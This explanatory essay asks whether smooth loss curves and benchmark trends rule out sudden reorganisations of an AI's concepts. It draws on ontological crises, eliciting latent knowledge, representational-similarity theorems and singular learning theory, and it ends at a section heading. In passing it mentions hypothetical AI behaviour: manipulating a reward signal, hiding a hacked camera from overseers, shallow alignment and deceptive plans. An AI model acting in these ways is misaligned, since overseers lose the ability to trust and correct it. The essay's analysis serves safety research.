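# Do Smooth Loss Curves and Benchmark Trends Rule Out Sudden Changes in an AI's World Model?

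## Ontological crises and the appeal to smooth curves

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things in its old picture of the world that have no clear counterpart in its new one. An agent's ontology, in this usage, is the set of entities, properties and states it uses to describe its surroundings. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, a reference entry on a forum for discussing AI and rationality, gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God, finds that motives drawn from the old view no longer make sense, and has to rebuild them to fit the new one.

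Some researchers worry that something similar could happen inside an AI system. People give the system its goals, by programming or training, through the concepts it has at the time. If further training suddenly reorganizes those concepts, the goals may end up referring to something else, or to nothing. A common reply is that sudden reorganization is unlikely because AI systems improve smoothly, with average error falling along regular curves and scores on broad tests rising predictably with computing power. The strength of this reply depends on which curves it refers to and on what has to change smoothly for a goal to keep its meaning.

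### A goal about atoms and a goal about a corridor

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is in effect about atoms. If the agent's ontology is replaced with a quantum one, in which atoms are not fundamental, the new ontology may contain no reference to them. The agent's predictions improve, but its utility function, which scores how desirable each possible state of the world is, covers only states that the agent no longer uses.

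One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal entirely in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same even if the agent changes its mind about what causes them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because builders want changes in the world, the signal is only a stand-in for those changes, and an agent may try to manipulate the signal.

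De Blanc used a case small enough to compute, an agent in a corridor. The agent first believes that the corridor has four places in a row. It can step left or right (a step into an end wall leaves it where it is), and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function assigns 1 to place 4 and 0 to the other three. It then discovers that the corridor has five places, and its utility function does not assign a value to any state of the new corridor.

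De Blanc's solution is to map new states back to old ones. If φ maps each state in the new ontology O₁ to a state in the old ontology O₀, and U is the utility function on O₀, then U∘φ gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. The map is probabilistic, so a new place may map to old place 2 or old place 3 with about even odds, and its utility is then about the average of theirs.

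To choose φ, de Blanc looked for the closest thing to a perfect structural match between the two models, ignoring how anyone had labelled the states. Each model has a table Tˣ for each action x, which holds the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A, which holds the probability of each observation in each state. A good φ, paired with a second map φ⁻¹ in the other direction (not always a true inverse, despite the notation), lets either model stand in for the other. Translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of a step there, translate the result back, and the answer should agree with what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ and A₀φ close to A₁, and the same should hold with the models exchanged. De Blanc's program scored each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability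 distribution approximates another, and searched for the pair of maps with the lowest total. The search got stuck at several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

| New place | Translation into the old corridor | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | place 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | place 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | place 2 or 3, about even odds | 0 | about 0.5 |
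| 4 | place 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | place 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the goal de Blanc chose, the method sends the agent to the right end of the longer corridor, which is the answer most people would give. That goal was easy to carry over because the agent's sensors single out the right end in both models. De Blanc did not try a goal about old place 3, but the same map would give new place 4 full value and new place 3 half, although nobody decided that any place should count for half. De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the new middle place comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276.

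De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models with fixed sensors and actions, and the computation becomes intractable for large models.

### Finding the goal inside a learned model

Alignment researchers use the term "ontology identification problem" for the task of giving an agent a goal that stays tied to "the same external facts", in the words of LessWrong, while the agent changes its representation of the world. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, uses the deliberately precise goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The designers can fail because they do not know what diamond ultimately is, since carbon atoms contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may be made of something more basic. They can also fail because they cannot find diamond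 in the agent's model of the world, even if they know exactly what diamond is.

According to Arbital, the difficulty of finding diamond in the model is likely to arise long before the agent discovers any new physics. An agent that finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds breaks the link between its model and a goal written for the old representation. The problem is therefore relevant to neural networks, whose representations change throughout training.

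Forbidding the agent to change its ontology would not help. Arbital describes an agent that can only entertain universes built from fundamental classical atoms. After seeing the results of quantum experiments, it would conclude that it lives in an atomic universe containing a giant computer that simulates quantum physics, and it would try to maximize diamond outside the simulation. A sensible agent would instead decide that a "carbon atom" had always been a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and lists no candidate formula for it. The step is partly a value judgement, because once the agent knows about neutrons, it must decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but weighs more, counts toward the diamond total.

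Nobody writes down a modern language model's ontology. In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. In post-training, they train it further on example answers and feedback to hold a conversation and behave as they intend. Both stages adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Whatever concepts the network has exist as patterns in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. A pattern that encodes something about the input is a representation, and the internal structure that the network uses to represent and predict its environment is its world model.

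In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) applied the problem to learned predictors. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. The owners want to know whether the diamond is really there, which a hacked camera would hide, so they want to read the answer from the predictor's internal model. Christiano and colleagues argued that, in the worst case, the model that predicts best may have dropped familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". They thought a clean shift, like the one from atoms to quanta, was unlikely. They worried far more about a "messy" mismatch, in which a network does part of its work in ways that no human would recognize as abstractions. They were unsure whether the language models of 2021 used mostly human concepts.

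The argument so far applies to gradual changes too. Suddenness matters because of the order in which developers train models. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia et al., 2025) tracked language models' stances on contested questions, such as immigration, through post-training. It found that the early stage, in which the model learns from example answers, generally sets those stances, and that later training on preferences between answers rarely re-aligns them. If values in a broader sense also settle early, a later burst of capability training could rearrange the concepts those values depend on, with little value training left to reconnect the two.

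In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares described a stark version of the worry, in which an AI's abilities leap forward until it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering, and the same leap exposes its alignment as shallow. Steven Byrnes reviewed the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and wrote that the disagreement is about whether an AI's motivations can withstand a long process of independent learning that keeps changing its ontology and its options. He thought the transition to such AI would probably be more gradual than a single training run. Some of this independent learning might also happen after training, and training curves would not record it.

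### The smooth-scaling reply

The reply starts from loss, the average penalty for a model's predictions over many tokens. Lower is better. The penalty for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in twenty gives 3.0. When developers train a series of models with increasing amounts of compute, the final losses tend to follow a scaling law, a fitted curve often of the form L = E + k/Cᵃ. Here C is the compute, E is a floor that more compute does not remove, and k and a are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor. Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, also tend to climb steadily when researchers average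 over many tasks. Single tasks sometimes show jumps, though researchers dispute whether these are real.

A defender of the reply has other arguments besides the shape of the curves. Training makes small adjustments to the weights, each of which tends to lower the loss. A network that lost working concepts before their replacements worked would predict badly in the meantime, and its loss would temporarily rise. Predicting ordinary text also uses nearly everything a model represents, including people and their wishes, so a general reorganization should disrupt many predictions at once. And general ability depends on many separate skills, so a breakthrough in one improves it only a little before the others become the limit. Large jumps have been rare in other technologies that many people were working hard to improve, for much the same reason.

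The human precedent, which pessimists often cite, may not apply to AI either. Quintin Pope argued in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that human capabilities rose sharply because culture began to preserve what people learned. In his account, evolution had changed brains slowly over generations, while each brain learned a great deal in its lifetime and lost nearly all of it at death. Developers do not discard a fully trained AI system after every small training step, so Pope saw no comparable body of lost learning that AI systems could suddenly begin to keep.

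The reply then needs to link smooth capability to stable goals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes an optimistic view, common among machine-learning researchers, that provides this link. On this view, developers can train a system to be honest early on, and it will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only a small update each time, while switching to dishonesty would take a larger one. The world model may therefore change a great deal over a whole training run, but never much between one correction and the next.

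This version of the smooth-scaling reply allows for surprises that are small or confined to one skill. It holds that a sudden and general reorganization of concepts would show up in the curves, and that because none does, there was probably no such reorganization. The first premise is hard to establish, and Paul Christiano and the essayist Gwern Branwen have argued over how much a smooth loss curve implies.

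### Which curve, and what is smooth

People who appeal to smooth curves may mean any of three plots. One shows the loss of a single network over the steps of its training run. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so researchers can later examine the network at a given step. This plot is the most direct evidence about reorganization because it follows one set of concepts as it changes over time.

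In a plot of final loss or benchmark score against model size, by contrast, each point represents a separate network, usually trained from its own random starting weights. If a model with ten billion weights divides up the world differently from a model with one billion, two networks have learned different ontologies, rather than one network reorganizing its own. Such a plot can still help a developer guess what the next, larger model will be able to do. But a developer who wants to reuse the small model's safety tests on the large one has a translation problem rather like de Blanc's.

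Analysts also plot the scores of released models by calendar date. There are few such models, and they differ in size, data and training methods. A commenter on *Continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that continuity is only an approximation here, since the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a discrete step, and that the disagreement is about the size of the steps. A trend that is smooth in compute can also be abrupt in time. If AI systems took over much of AI research and the inputs to training grew faster, ability could rise sharply within months and still follow the same scaling law.

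All three plots show a model's outputs, meaning its probabilities and answers. The model's internal features, which lie beneath these outputs, are patterns in its activations that encode particular things. Researchers look for them with probes, simple classifiers that they train to read a given concept from the activations. The model's ontology is distinct from both its outputs and its features. It consists of the entities and properties the model distinguishes and how it relates them to each other.

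De Blanc's corridor shows that models with different ontologies can produce the same outputs. An agent that starts at the left end and takes two steps to the right will see "neither end" after each step, whether the corridor has four places or five. Only a third step distinguishes the two models, so they have exactly the same loss as long as the agent never walks the full length. An agent can also move from one model to the other gradually, by raising its confidence in the fifth place from 1 percent to 99 percent, even though there is no corridor with four and a half places. At 1 percent it already needs φ, or something like it, to assign a value to the five-place possibility.

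The Alignment Research Center described a similar possibility for neural networks, as a counterexample to the optimistic view about honesty. A predictor might acquire a second, fundamentally different way of modelling its subject and average the two sets of predictions. The center's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A predictor can model it cell by cell or by tracking "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid. If the old method gives the correct next token a probability of 0.2 and the new one, with a weight of 1 percent, gives it 0.6, the combined probability is 0.204. The loss on that token falls only from 1.609 to 1.590 nats, so the loss curve barely changes. But anyone who wants to translate the predictor's internal state into human terms now needs a complete second translation for the new method, all at once. The case is hypothetical,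 and a method with a weight of 1 percent has little influence on behaviour at first, so developers might have time to notice it as its weight grew.

A network's features can also change while its ontology stays the same. After further training, the network may encode the same concept in a different pattern, so that an old probe fails. Values can be ambiguous in the same way, depending on how researchers measure them. *Value Drifts* defines a model's values by the stance it takes in its answers, and that stance could stay the same while the concepts behind it changed. A sudden change can also be harmless. The agent in the corridor replaces its whole ontology at once and still walks to the right end.

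Whether a change looks sudden also depends on how training progress is measured. In a run of one million steps, a change that lasts 1,000 steps fills a thousandth of the width of an ordinary axis. Training plots often use a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in steps gets equal space. On that axis, the same change fills 5 percent of the width if it happens between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but less than a hundredth of one percent if it begins at step 900,000. Those 1,000 steps can also use more compute in a very large model than the whole training run of a small one. In a series of models spaced a factor of ten apart in compute, any change that falls between two neighbouring models looks like a jump, even if it would have looked gradual with more models in between.

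For safety, the most useful timescale for judging whether a change is sudden is probably the interval between checks. According to LessWrong, developers might detect a change in an AI's ontology and fix it, or might miss it until something goes wrong. If a change lasts 1,000 steps, developers who test the model every 100 steps will test it about ten times during the change, but with a test every 10,000 steps, the whole change can happen between two tests.

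## What argument and mathematics can settle

In 2021 and 2022, researchers argued online about how much one can infer from a smooth curve. Most wanted to forecast what AI systems would be able to do, and only occasionally discussed what happens inside a network. Arithmetic or theorems can settle some of their disagreements, but others require experiments.

### The forum exchanges

Christiano argued in an earlier essay that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one that already transforms the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, responded point by point in a discussion published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that there is always a precursor. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. But he argued that a precursor with 95 percent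 of the technology may not have even 10 percent of the effect. Chimpanzees, in his estimate, have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact. Christiano attributed this gap to the fact that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology. AI developers optimize directly for usefulness, so he expected it to grow more steadily.

The argument turned to loss curves when another participant, Matthew Barnett, plotted successive language models' scores on Penn Treebank, an old test of how well a model predicts text. GPT-3 had startled many people in 2020, but its score was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend. Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have used the trend to predict what GPT-3 would be able to do, because nobody knew in advance which score would make a model useful. He believed the overall curve was smooth because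 it averaged out hundreds or thousands of "stacked sigmoids", S-shaped curves that each start slowly, rise quickly and level off.

Yudkowsky sided with Gwern, objecting that smooth trends do not show where the important thresholds are. He argued that someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets might know the loss at which each important ability appears, but nobody has, so we cannot predict when those abilities will arrive by extrapolating the loss. One commenter replied that this view was testable and told him to name a jump that Christiano did not expect, define it precisely and propose a bet. Christiano offered to extrapolate revenue, jobs or any existing benchmark, and was sceptical of a position whose holder could not propose a measure.

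Yudkowsky and Christiano did eventually bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the debate, reports that they needed three more months to find this question on which they disagreed. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at more than 16 percent. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about progress, since the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. At the odds they had given, the result favours Yudkowsky's outlook by about two to one, but the bet concerned the date of a milestone, and its result is compatible with any view of what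 happened inside the models.

On seven tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply as models grew. The log-likelihood of the answers, the logarithm of the probability a model gives them, rose smoothly on the same tasks. In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Ethan Perez took this as a sign that developers could foresee such jumps by tracking log-likelihoods, perhaps even for dangerous behaviour such as seeking power. He later clarified that he meant foreseeing whether a behaviour would arrive, not when.

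Christiano considered the smooth graphs good evidence of "much smoother underlying changes in the model", and attributed the abruptness to the behaviour or the way it was scored. He added that the gradual change might be the sum of very many tiny discrete ones. Gwern saw no reason to think the smooth curve reflected the inside of the network better than the jagged one. Perez had not plotted log-likelihoods for the tasks without jumps, so nobody could tell whether those looked any different. Gwern also offered the counterexample of induction heads, a copying mechanism that forms abruptly in language models while the overall loss barely changes. Christiano replied that induction was one small contributor to the loss, and that larger models probably go through many such events without a visible change in the loss. He thought this a poor explanation for the BIG-bench tasks, because there the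 smooth and jagged curves came from the same questions.

Another commenter imagined measuring how likely a chimpanzee is to come up with algebra. The log-likelihood would be close to minus infinity, even though humans are only one species away. The analogy is not exact, because a language model assigns every string of tokens some probability. If a model picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular 50-token proof would have a log-likelihood of about −541 nats, which is very low but can still rise from one model to the next. But larger models get better at writing coherent text of every kind, so the probability they assign to a coherent deceptive plan may rise even if their tendency to deceive does not.

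Christiano and Gwern both accepted that a smooth total can contain abrupt changes. They differed over how large those changes are and whether a smooth curve on one task is enough to dismiss them. For an agent's goals, it also matters whether the changes happen independently. A thousand small conceptual changes spread over a training run amount to gradual revision, but the same changes within a few hundred steps could produce an ontological crisis.

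### What averaging hides

If a model uses a skill on a fraction p of all tokens, and the skill lowers the loss on each of those tokens by d nats, acquiring it lowers the average loss by p × d. Suppose the skill matters for one token in 100,000 and lowers the loss there by 2 nats, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 7.4. The average loss then falls by 0.00002 nats. If the average loss was 2 nats, that is a drop of 0.001%. The model could acquire the skill in a single training step and nobody would see it on the plot. A thousand skills like this, acquired at scattered times, would lower the loss by 0.02 nats in total, and the plot would show a gentle slope. In the quantization model, covered in a later section, the whole loss curve is a sum of this kind.

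The change is easy to see on the right tokens. In a million tokens of test text, the skill comes up about ten times, and on those ten tokens the loss drops by 2 nats. Christiano similarly guessed that when a capability surprises people, they will usually find in retrospect that they did not know what to measure. Developers can list concepts that an AI's goals depend on, such as honesty or consent, and track the loss on passages where those concepts matter, but they cannot do this for concepts they do not know the model has.

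A smooth loss curve is good evidence against a sudden, broad improvement or breakdown in prediction, because averaging over tokens would not hide either one. If a reorganization improved the prediction of three tokens in ten by 0.1 nats each, the loss would fall by 0.03 nats. Developers would notice that drop if it happened within a few hundred steps late in training, when the curve is nearly flat.

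But p × d counts only the net gain in prediction. If a new set of concepts predicts exactly as well as the old set, d is zero, and the loss does not change however many tokens the new concepts affect. Defenders of the smooth-scaling reply say that a network would predict badly midway through such a swap. This is true if the network has to take the old concepts apart first, but not necessarily if it builds the new ones alongside them and then shifts weight between the two, as in the Alignment Research Center's example of the Game of Life.

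### What a low loss guarantees

A low loss does constrain a model's outputs. A model's excess loss e is the gap between its loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on the same text. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's. Another way to compare two sets of probabilities is their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. It runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts the total variation distance at no more than the square root of half the KL divergence. The same limit holds for averages over many contexts. Since the distance between two models is at most the sum of their distances from the truth, two models with excess losses e₁ and e₂ differ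 on average by at most

√(e₁/2) + √(e₂/2).

If both excess losses are 0.02 nats, each term is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. Models can come very close to this limit. Suppose in some context the next word is "he" half the time and "she" half the time. One model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4. Both have the same excess loss, about 0.0204 nats, and their total variation distance is 0.2.

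The limit on how much two checkpoints can differ depends on how far the loss is above its floor, not on how smooth the loss curve is. Two checkpoints with exactly the same loss can differ by nearly that limit. If three or more words could come next in a context, a network can even move from one such checkpoint to the other without the loss changing.

The guarantee is weak for many purposes. If two models each have an excess loss of 0.5 nats, the limit on how much their predictions can differ reaches 1 and excludes nothing. Excess loss also adds up over a passage, so two models with an excess of 0.02 nats per token reach 0.5 nats after 25 tokens, and the inequality no longer restricts how differently they treat whole passages of that length. The excess may also be unevenly distributed. If all of it falls on 4 percent of contexts, the models have an excess of 0.5 nats on those contexts, where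 the limit is again 1. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on natural text, so developers would do better to compare two checkpoints' probabilities directly on a large sample.

All of this applies only to text drawn from the same source as the training data. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a standard example of what can happen when conditions differ from training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it kept moving right. "Go to the coin" and "move right" had produced the same behaviour throughout training, so the training loss would have been the same whichever goal the agent had learned.

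### Different representations behind similar outputs

In the last step of its computation, a language model has a list of M numbers, f, that represents the context, and a list of the same length, g, for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, written f·g. It then converts the scores to probabilities. If A is any invertible matrix, one can replace f with Af and every g with A⁻ᵀg, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse, and every score stays the same:

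(Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = f·g.

For example, f = (2, 1) and g = (1, 3) give a score of 5. If A adds the second entry of f to the first, the new lists are (3, 1) and (1, 2). The score is still 5, even though the internal numbers have changed.

This case is trivial on its own, like converting a map from miles to kilometres. The model still draws the same distinctions, and a retrained linear probe can read any concept from Af as well as the original probe could read it from f. To challenge the smooth-scaling reply, a sceptic needs an example in which the outputs agree but no such conversion exists.

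*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem that favours the smooth-scaling reply. If two models of this kind give exactly the same probabilities for every input and token, their final-layer representations are equivalent, meaning they can differ only by an invertible matrix. The theorem requires the vectors for contexts and tokens to span all M dimensions of the representation. A model like GPT-2 easily meets this condition, since it has about 50,000 tokens and thousands of dimensions at most.

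Training never makes two models exactly equal, though, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that the conclusion need not hold when models are only approximately equal. In a two-dimensional version of their construction, the vectors for several labels lie around a circle, all with length ρ, and the representation of each input points toward the vector for its correct label. A second model has the labels in a different order around the circle, with the inputs moved to match. As ρ grows, both models give nearly all the probability to the correct label, and the KL divergence between them goes to zero. The input representations in each model don't change as ρ grows, and no matrix converts one arrangement into the other. In a simulated pair, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. A standard measure of similarity, which equals 1 when two representations are linearly equivalent,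 never rose above 0.001.

The order around the circle determines which categories are neighbours. In this construction, two models give almost identical answers but differ in how their categories relate to one another, and those relations are part of an ontology.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and forced each network to represent every image with just two numbers. Trucks ended up between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the similarity between their representations was only 0.55. Their outputs were not nearly equal, however, since the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1 nats. Two dimensions are also very few for ten categories, and a large language model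 has far more. In separate tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which suggests that the problem may shrink with size.

The KL divergence is a weak test here because it barely reflects differences between very small probabilities. When a network gives "truck" nearly all the probability for a photograph, it may give "ship" one in a million or one in a billion. The loss hardly changes, but the logarithms differ by almost 7 nats, and they carry information about where the network places trucks relative to ships. Nielsen and colleagues defined another distance that takes these logarithms into account, and proved that closeness in this distance limits how much two representations can differ. If the distance is ε and the representations have M dimensions, the limit is 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means complete dissimilarity. With 1,000 dimensions, ε has to be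 below 0.0005 for the theorem to exclude anything. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for this limit to be useful, even with two dimensions.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), extended the result to distillation, in which developers train a student network to copy a teacher's output probabilities. A low KL divergence between the two networks' outputs guarantees similar representations if no probability is too close to zero, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to minimize KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's raw scores kept more of these concepts.

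These results show that loss does not determine a network's representation, but not that representations drift during training. Nielsen and colleagues compared networks from separate starting points, and the distilled student was a different network from its teacher. A single network in training starts each step with its existing representation, and there is little pressure to rearrange its categories unless doing so lowers the loss. The theorems also cover only the final layer. No comparable theorem is known for earlier layers, where much of a model's world model presumably resides, so even identical outputs do not guarantee similar representations there.

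Some concepts may be safer than others from sudden changes in an AI's world model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, considered two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They asked when Alice can be certain that her variable can be calculated from Bob's, whatever variables Bob uses, and found two conditions. The separate parts of the observations must be independent of each other given the value of Alice's variable, and each part alone must be enough to reveal that variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both. Any chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the details of a distant one.

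The conditions are sufficient because Bob's variables have to account for whatever the parts have in common, so they must contain anything that every part reveals. The conditions are necessary because Bob is free to use the full details of one part as his hidden variable. If Alice's variable cannot be read from that part alone, she has no guarantee that his variable contains it. Wentworth and Lorell proved that both results still hold approximately when the conditions are only nearly satisfied.

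The goal of De Blanc's agent, to keep a region at a particular temperature, therefore had a good chance of surviving a change of physics. The same is not true of a goal about standing at old place 3 in the corridor, because a single observation of "neither end" does not reveal the place. It is unclear where concepts like consent or harm fall. People can often recognize cruelty from many separate parts of a scene, while consent may depend on a single fact that nothing else reveals. The theorem also assumes that both reasoners already make the same predictions, whereas further training usually changes a model's predictions. It guarantees that a translation exists, but not that an AI's goals would follow it.

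### How small steps add up to a fast switch

Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights in small steps. A network's activations and outputs vary continuously with its weights, so with small enough steps nothing inside it truly jumps. Yudkowsky had already conceded that some part of the process is always continuous. Continuity leaves open how fast a change can be relative to the interval between checks.

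Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved a simple case exactly, which Levine recounts. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row and do nothing else. If the training data contains a pattern of strength s, and a two-layer network starts in a suitably balanced state, the amount a of the pattern it has learned obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

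where τ sets the unit of time. The rate of learning is proportional to a itself, because each layer can make use of the pattern only to the extent that the other already does. Take s and τ to be 1. If a starts at 0.001, it reaches one half after about 3.5 units of time. If it starts at 0.000001, it needs about 6.9. In both cases the climb from 10 percent to 90 percent takes about 2.2 units. A smaller starting value makes the wait longer and leaves the climb as quick as before, so on a plot of the whole run the change looks more sudden. A network with several patterns to learn acquires the strongest first, and if the climbs are far enough apart, its training loss falls like a staircase.

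Another way to get a fast switch is symmetry breaking. A ball balanced on top of a ridge has no reason to roll to one side or the other, and it may stay there for a while, but the smallest nudge grows until the ball is in one of the valleys. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, applied the standard equation for this, known as a pitchfork bifurcation, to the emergence of concepts in neural networks:

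dx/dt = (β − β_c)x − αx³ + noise.

When β is below the critical value β_c, any disturbance in x dies away. Once β exceeds β_c, x = 0 is unstable, and x moves toward either +√((β − β_c)/α) or −√((β − β_c)/α), depending on the noise. At first x grows exponentially but is too small to see. If it grows at a rate of 0.001 per step, it takes about 11,500 steps to get from 0.000001 to 0.1, and it stays below 0.01 for the first 80 percent of that time.

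In Yang's application, x measures how far apart a set of cluster centres have moved. Yang used these centres to group a network's internal activations without influencing the network. β is the precision of the clusters, and β_c is 1 divided by the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. As the activations spread out, β_c falls, and once β exceeds it, the single clump of centres can split. In a network trained on modular arithmetic, a standard setting for grokking, β passed β_c within about 40 steps. By step 100, β/β_c was above 1, some 8,400 steps before the network's accuracy on unseen problems began to change.

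That long lag is encouraging for anyone who wants early warning. But Yang defines the emergence of concepts by the behaviour of the attached clusters, and the crossing shows only that the activations can be split into groups, which the network may not yet use. The "lottery" in the title has even less to do with a model's own ontology, because Yang froze the small language model, Pythia-160M, and trained only sparse autoencoders, which break its activations down into a dictionary of simpler features. The features that best matched single parts of speech after 5 percent of this training were still much purer than the rest at the end.

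### The Bayesian account of phase transitions

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, has a precise account of sudden switches, but for a different kind of learner. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It assigns a probability to every possible setting and revises these probabilities, called the posterior, as data comes in. The theory compares regions of weight space by their free energy, which is approximately

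F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of data points, L is the best loss in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The learning coefficient λ measures complexity. It is small if many weight settings in the region work almost equally well, and large if the weights have to be tuned precisely. Regions with lower free energy get more of the posterior. A difference of 1 in F changes the odds between two regions by a factor of about 2.7.

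With little data, the λ log n term matters most, and the learner favours a simple solution even if it fits worse. The nL term grows faster, so a more complex solution takes over once its gain in fit outweighs its cost. Suppose the complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.001 and a λ that is higher by 10. The two are level when 0.001n = 10 log n, which happens near n = 117,000. The complex solution's share of the posterior rises from 1 percent to 99 percent between about 112,000 and 122,000 data points. During that interval, which adds only 9 percent to the data, the learner abandons one solution almost completely for another, and its average loss falls by about 0.001 nats. (The formula leaves out constants and smaller terms, which can shift the switching point.)

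Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network small enough to analyse by hand. Its task is to compress six features into two numbers and then reconstruct the features. Each feature is represented by an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves one feature out, with a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7. A hexagon includes all six, with a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. The theory predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 600. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the actual posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700.

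The switch is a small example of restructuring. The angle between neighbouring arrows has to shrink from 72 degrees to 60 to fit the sixth feature, so adding that feature changes how the network represents the other five. But those five features are still there afterwards, and a goal defined by one of them would have an obvious counterpart in the new arrangement.

Early solutions can also be wrong. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) points out that a solution that fits well on average and has a low λ can dominate the posterior for small to moderate n, even though a correct solution dominates in the limit of large n. By analogy, a learner might use a crude stand-in for a concept like honesty for a long stretch of training, then quickly replace it with a more accurate concept. Any goal tied to the stand-in would need a new referent. The change might be an improvement, since the new concept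 could be closer to what the developers meant.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to real training. A Bayesian posterior covers all regions of weight space at once, and its probability can shift from one region to a distant one. Gradient descent follows a single path, and a barrier of high loss can keep it out of a region with high posterior probability. Chen and colleagues write that there is no necessary relation between transitions in the posterior and transitions during gradient descent. They never observed the switch from pentagon to hexagon in their gradient descent runs, although the theory had predicted it well for the posterior.

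Chen and colleagues did observe other switches in those runs. The loss stayed level while the network was near one arrangement of arrows, then dropped as the network moved to another, and the estimated λ rose with each drop. This matches the Bayesian account, in which a learner accepts more complexity in return for a better fit. They proposed that every switch in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but that not every Bayesian switch has a counterpart in training. Their evidence comes from one tiny network, and in one set of runs they chose the starting weights to make switches easier to see.

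Another difficulty is that n counts data points, whereas a training curve counts steps. The two grow together in a single pass through a body of text, but no theorem allows one to be substituted for the other. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to the stages that researchers see in gradient descent. Some connection is plausible, and Levine cites work that derives gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update. Researchers have since estimated λ in language models during training, as a later section discusses. The connection is unproven even for deep linear networks, where the staircase can be calculated exactly. The plateaus in these networks lie at saddle points, from which the loss can still fall, and Levine notes that the usual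 definition of λ does not apply there.

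## Re-scored benchmarks: is sudden ability an effect of the metric?

Sudden changes in language models first drew wide attention through test scores. In 2022, researchers described dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did well, with few scores in between. Critics answered that the jumps came from how the tests were scored. Most of the evidence on both sides compares finished models of different sizes, so it is only indirect evidence about how a single network's concepts change during training.

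### The jumps that started the debate

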